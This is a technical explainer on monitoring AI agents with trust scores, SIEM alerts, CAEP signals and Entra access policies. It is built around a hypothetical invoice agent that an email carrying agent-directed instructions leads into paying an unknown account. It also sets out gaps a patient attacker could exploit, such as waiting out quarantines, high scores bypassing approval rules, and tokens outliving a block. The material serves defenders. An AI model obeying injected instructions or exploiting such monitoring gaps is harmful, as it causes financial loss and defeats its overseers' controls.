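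The counters also have weaknesses. By default, the quarantine ends after 15 minutes and the counts of failures and refusals return to zero, so a patient attacker could make ten attempts, wait out the quarantine that the tenth triggers, and start again. The calibration guide requires a person to reinstate a quarantined agent, which is safer but contradicts the specification. Separate counters also can't combine weak signals. An agent with eight refusals, 15 failures in a row and 90 calls in a minute would trigger none of the three counters, while a score could add the evidence together. That is the strongest reason to use a score, but none of these studies has measured how often it matters with real agents.

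A company that wants both score-based permissions and checks that don't depend on past behaviour should decide which takes precedence. In Microsoft's monitoring tutorial, the first rule "unconditionally" allows every agent with a score of 900 or more. In the identity tutorial's example policy, the same kind of rule comes before the one that requires approval for access to personal data, so agents with high scores bypass those checks.

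A safer design would let the score take permissions away but never waive a fixed rule. The manufacturer could cut the invoice agent's limit from €20,000 to €1,000 when its score falls, or send more of its payments to a manager for approval. A payment to an account missing from the supplier's file would need a phone call to the supplier, whatever the agent's score.

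## Sending scores to existing security monitoring

If the invoice agent's trust score falls, the gateway in front of the payment tool can refuse its next payment. But unless the scoring software also alerts other systems, the security team won't know the score has fallen, and the agent will keep its access to the mailbox and the supplier database.

Suppose a minute after the €18,400 payment, an automatic check finds that the account isn't in the supplier's file and labels the payment anomalous. Under AGENTCAP's default rule, the agent's score drops from 0.800 to 0.560, which is too low for it to send money. Somebody still has to find out whether the same email reached other agents and ask the bank to recall the payment.

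### What the event should contain

The scoring software could send this event, in which all the values are invented:

```json
{
  "event_id": "score-change-0417",
  "time": "2026-08-04T14:03:05Z",
  "expires": "2026-08-04T18:03:05Z",
  "agent": "ap-agent-01",
  "acting_for": "l.moreau",
  "owner": "head of accounts payable",
  "old_score": 0.800,
  "new_score": 0.560,
  "scale": "0 to 1, higher is better",
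  "scoring_rule": "version 3",
  "model": "example-model-2026-06-01",
  "reasons": ["paid an account missing from the supplier's file"],
  "action_records": [41, 42, 43],
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c"
}
```

An analyst could open record 43 to see the account and record 42 to see what the manager approved, then call the owner. The analyst could use the trace identifier to find the task's other records. IETF's draft specification *AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026) similarly requires an identifier for each event and a session identifier shared by all records used together, and recommends shared trace identifiers.

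An analyst who received only "ap-agent-01: 0.56" would have to find all this by hand. They couldn't tell from the score whether the agent had just paid a thief or was recovering from a false alarm last week. The score's meaning also depends on the product. Under AGENTCAP's example policy, an agent with a score of 0.56 can't send money, while 560 out of 1000 is a standard score in Microsoft's toolkit.

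The two version fields help analysts separate an agent's behaviour from changes around it. If 30 agents lose points the morning after a model update, the analyst should look at the model first. If they lose points after a change to the scoring rule, the agents may have done nothing unusual.

The expiry time prevents the receiver from using an old score to decide what an agent may do. If no newer event has arrived by 18:03, the receiver should treat the score as unknown and request a new one. Products handle expiry differently. For user accounts, Microsoft removes low risk levels after six months but keeps medium and high ones until somebody resolves or dismisses them.

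### Collecting the event as a log

The simplest route is to send the event to the SIEM with the company's other logs. Analysts can then search for it, but they get no alert unless someone has written a rule for it. A common schema makes such rules easier to write because logs from different products use the same field names.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is one such schema. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a set of fields for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. One object in the set describes the model, and the other describes the exchange of messages, including token use and each participant's role. lmodel's *Class*, a reference page for the schema, shows that products can add these objects to events about API calls, data stores and running programs.

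These fields describe AI activity better than they describe an agent's standing in a company. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, records an agent as a user of type "AI Agent". It puts the tool's inputs, the model and the agent's reasoning in a section called `unmapped`, which holds data with no agreed place in the schema. A search for agents would work on logs from any product that followed this guide, but a search for falling trust scores would work only if every product happened to use the same name for the score.

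Microsoft has a separate schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM. The schema lists fields for the agents at both ends of an exchange, the user, the model and the tool, but none for a trust score, an owner or an expiry time. It was at version 0.1.0, so a company may have to update its rules as the schema changes.

Neither schema sets a time limit for delivery. The delay depends on how often the company's software forwards logs and how often the SIEM searches them. Companies can also export Entra's own risk data to a SIEM. Microsoft keeps risk detections for only 90 days, so an investigator may need the exported copy later.

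### Adding up points from several sources

Many SIEMs can combine weak evidence before they alert anyone, a method called risk-based alerting. Each suspicious event adds points to an asset or identity, and Splunk raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold. Splunk describes three kinds of alert:

- more than 100 points within 24 hours
- events from three different data sources about one machine within three days
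- several tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, within seven days

These periods are how far back each rule looks, so an alert can come much sooner. Elastic, which makes another SIEM, recalculates its scores every hour from the past 30 days of alerts, grouped by host, user or service.

The falling trust score might be one of three pieces of evidence, with invented points:

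| Evidence | Points | Identity in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The email contains text that resembles instructions to an agent | 30 | The shared mailbox |
| The trust score falls to 0.560 | 40 | `ap-agent-01` |
| The payment goes to an account missing from the supplier's file | 40 | `l.moreau` |

The points add up to 110, but the SIEM raises no alert because it has recorded them under three identities. The company would have to use its ownership register and the tokens to link the mailbox and the clerk's session to the agent before the SIEM could raise one.

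Even then, the total would be misleading. The trust score fell because of the payment, so the last two rows count the payment twice. Without the duplicate, the total is 70, which is below the threshold. Giving points to the underlying events and attaching the trust score as background would be safer. If the manufacturer wants an alert whenever money goes to an unknown account, it can give that event enough points to cross the threshold alone.

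### Telling other systems directly

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one system tell another about a security change without waiting for an analyst. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages about sessions and access. According to a FOSDEM presentation, the sender packs each event into a token and either pushes the token to the receiver or lets the receiver collect it. The receiver then acknowledges it.

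Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, include "human or robotic users" among the subjects of these messages. The main part of a message about the invoice agent might look like this, with the name of the event type shortened:

```json
"risk-level-change": {
  "principal": "USER",
  "previous_level": "LOW",
  "current_level": "MEDIUM",
  "risk_reason": "PAYMENT_TO_UNKNOWN_ACCOUNT",
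  "event_timestamp": 1785852185
}
```

The standard allows only `LOW`, `MEDIUM` and `HIGH`, so the manufacturer has to decide which trust scores match each level. If `MEDIUM` covered scores from 0.5 to 0.8, a later fall from 0.560 to 0.510 would produce no message. The levels could also mean different things in the two systems. In Entra, a high level means Microsoft is confident that somebody has compromised the account, while the manufacturer might use `HIGH` for an agent that keeps making mistakes.

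A `session-revoked` message is less ambiguous than a message about a change in risk level because it reports a decision the sender has already made. When the risk level changes, the receiver has to choose its own response. The mailbox provider might end the agent's session, ask for another login or do nothing.

Each message can contain the time of the change and the time the sender issued the message, so a receiver can measure part of the delay. The two times are 168 seconds apart in Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's example of a risk-level change, but that figure isn't a measurement of a real system. A receiver that collects messages once an hour could add up to an hour to the delay.

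Support for risk levels is still patchy. The receiver in SailPoint's *Enhancement* now accepts them and matches each one to an identity. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changed device compliance, but not changed risk levels. The profile isn't final, and in September the working group agreed to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

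CAEP has no standard event for unusual agent behaviour, so a DZone example in which an agent reads invoices in bulk adds custom events for anomalies and attempts to gain more privileges. Custom events can carry every field in the invoice agent's event, but only receivers that have agreed on the format can use them. The OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025) show that the working group behind CAEP has discussed agents. The notes list "CAEP Agentic bindings" and mention transactions made on someone else's behalf.

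### Blocking a risky agent in Microsoft Entra

Conditional Access is the part of Entra that checks a company's policies before issuing an access token for a resource. Under a risk-based policy, Conditional Access denies the token if the agent's risk level is too high, which blocks the agent from the resource or another agent.

The risk level comes from Entra's own detections, which don't include trust scores from other software. The fall to 0.560 would therefore have no effect until an administrator chose "Confirm compromise", which sets the level to high.

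Microsoft supplies a policy that blocks high-risk agents, and a company can add its own to block medium-risk ones, according to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*. Agents with their own user accounts need a second policy, because a policy for agent identities doesn't cover those accounts. Microsoft warns that without any such policy, Entra can record that an agent is high-risk and still issue it tokens.

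Entra applies these policies only when it issues or refreshes a token. If the invoice agent received an hour-long token at 14:00 and an administrator confirmed the compromise at 14:05, the agent might be able to use the token until 15:00. Microsoft explains that some resources can react sooner to certain events. The policies don't apply to an agent that uses an API key instead of an Entra token.

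#### Agents that act for a user

The policy wouldn't have blocked the invoice agent in any case, because the clerk is the subject of the agent's token. When the agent exchanges the clerk's token for a new one, Entra applies the policies written for the clerk. PowerDMARC, an email-security company, confirms that Entra doesn't consider the agent's risk in this decision.

A policy based on the clerk's risk would be a poor substitute because it could lock the clerk out of unrelated work. Entra can also let users clear their own risk by changing their password, which would not remove a malicious email from the agent's prompt.

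The company has two better choices. An administrator can disable the agent, which blocks all its sign-ins through Entra. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes policies that block tokens for agents acting on behalf of users, without disabling the agents themselves. Such a policy could interrupt many agents at once, so it suits a company-wide emergency better than a single suspicious payment.

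#### Trying a policy without enforcing it

In report-only mode, Entra logs what a policy would have blocked but lets the agent continue. Microsoft recommends starting new block policies this way, and PowerDMARC suggests at least a week. A week may be too short for a payroll agent that runs once a month.

A trial with no blocked sign-ins also proves little about a policy that blocks only high-risk agents, because there may have been no such agents that week. To test the policy, the company could create a harmless agent, mark it as compromised and check that the sign-in log shows a refusal.

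### What an agent can do in the meantime

The next table compares some of these delays with the work an agent could do before anyone responded. It assumes that the invoice agent spreads its 100 daily actions over eight hours.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Actions at one per second | Actions by the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 seconds | The example message in CAEP | 168 | Fewer than 1 |
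| 10 minutes | Upper limit for real-time detections to appear in Entra's reports | 600 | 2 |
| 1 hour | Longest wait for Elastic's next calculation | 3,600 | 12 or 13 |
| 48 hours | Upper limit for offline detections to appear in Entra's reports | 172,800 | 200 |

At four actions per invoice, the invoice agent could handle 50 invoices in 48 hours. The imagined fleet of 500 agents would take 86.4 million actions in that time. Entra's limits apply to its reports, and a policy might act sooner, but delays can add up. The response to an offline detection may have to wait for the SIEM's next calculation, then for an analyst, and then for the agent's current token to expire.

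No route in the table would have stopped the first fraudulent payment, because the money left before the score fell. Only a check before the payment could have stopped it. A fast response can still prevent later losses and improve the chance of recovering the money.

### Which responses to automate

Bhatia and Neuman argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) that an agent should need more confidence before taking an action that is harder to reverse. The same test is useful for deciding how to respond to a falling score.

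| Response | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the agent's next payment | Software | A short delay rarely matters |
| Send more payments to a manager | Software | Someone can quickly undo it |
| Suspend deletion of related logs | Software | It interrupts no work |
| Ask the bank to recall the money | A person, urgently | The payment may be genuine |
| Disable the agent everywhere | Usually a person | It may leave other tasks unfinished |
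| Suspend the clerk's account | A person | The clerk may have done nothing wrong |
| Restore the agent's authority | A person | The cause may still be there |

Firm evidence of continuing harm should be an exception. If an agent is sending customer records to an unknown address, software should cut the connection without waiting for anyone. The weaker the evidence, the milder an automatic response should be, particularly since most alarms are false.

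#### What stopping an agent can break

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new problems. If the invoice agent has changed the supplier's bank details but hasn't yet paid, blocking the payment leaves the wrong account on file for next month's payment. If it has paid but hasn't marked the invoice as paid, a replacement agent may pay again.

Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then passes the application to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses both the deposit and the flat. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or accepted the loss of privacy to save the deposit.

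Bhatia and Neuman's remedy builds on sagas, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a process with an action to undo it. Existing agent systems keep these undo steps in the plan for the task. Bhatia and Neuman would put them in the token that grants the authority, because another company's agent receives the token but not the plan. A token that lets an agent reserve money, for example, would also let it release the money if the task failed.

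The idea has practical problems, several of which they acknowledge:

- Recipients can check some tokens without contacting a central server, which makes it hard to tell every agent that someone has cancelled the task.
- Simply restarting an agent is unsafe, because the model may write a slightly different request the second time.
- No token can recover a forfeited deposit or make someone forget an email.

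If a loss can't be reversed, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the user before it stops. The user would see what the agent had completed, undone and left pending, and what was irreversible. An audit log written for investigators is a poor substitute for this summary when someone has five minutes to decide.

Their advice is hard to follow during an attack, because a compromised agent shouldn't carry on while a user sleeps. The IETF draft lists options between continuing a task and terminating it, such as saving its state or restricting it. The harness could save the task and hold the next outside call until somebody answers. This would limit the damage, though the deadline for the flat could still pass.

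Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could encourage developers to weaken the checks that prevent mistakes. They suggest that every reversal should lower the responsible agent's reputation, even if no harm remains. Nobody has measured whether easy recovery has this effect in agent systems, and the penalty could discourage developers from making reversals they ought to make.

### Scores that cross company boundaries

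Suppose the supplier's sales agent contacts the manufacturer's invoice agent directly and presents a trust score of 0.93. Bhatia and Neuman argue that such a score can be worse than none, because the manufacturer's developers might treat another company's estimate as a fact, whereas without a score the manufacturer would know it had to make its own checks.

The manufacturer would have three options, none of them good:

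1. It could accept the score, along with whatever standards the supplier used to calculate it.
2. It could make its own assessment, but it probably lacks the conversations and records it would need.
3. It could ask the supplier for the evidence, which might expose other customers' data.

Bhatia and Neuman would let a score cross the boundary only with a cryptographic summary of its evidence, and would otherwise drop it. They suspect it may be impossible to make a summary short enough to protect the data and still meaningful, but they call this a conjecture and offer no experiment.

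Their argument is strongest for a score that estimates whether one action matches what a user wanted, because that estimate depends on a particular conversation. A score built from months of behaviour depends less on any one exchange, but the recipient still can't see the formula, the detections or the incidents behind it. The danger also depends on how the recipient uses the score. A manufacturer that checked the account number regardless of the score would face little risk from receiving a score of 0.93.

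Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, propose that organisations share more about agents' reputations, using scores based on delays, errors and safety violations in many agents' interactions. Like eBay's ratings, these scores would help a company avoid an agent that had failed elsewhere, even if the agent had passed every test of its software and identity.

Pooling reports reduces dependence on one company's judgement, but someone could create false identities to praise an agent or discredit a competitor's. Wibowo and Polyzos list resistance to this as an open research problem. Participants would also have to agree on which events to count. One company might report every refused request as a safety violation, while another might report only proven attacks.

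The two papers differ most on how much evidence companies can share. Wibowo and Polyzos support common incident reports that record an agent's decisions without revealing a company's proprietary methods. Bhatia and Neuman doubt that anyone can always separate the decisions from the methods.

Specific facts are easier to share than scores. Wibowo and Polyzos describe signed claims from recognised bodies, such as proof that an agent is a company's official customer-support agent. They also suggest giving an unfamiliar agent test tasks before relying on it. The manufacturer could check the results of both methods for itself, though neither would show whether today's invoice is genuine.

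Companies could share incidents in the same form. A report such as "We disabled this agent at 14:03 because it paid an unverified account" reveals little about other customers, and the recipient can act on it without knowing how the sender calculates trust.
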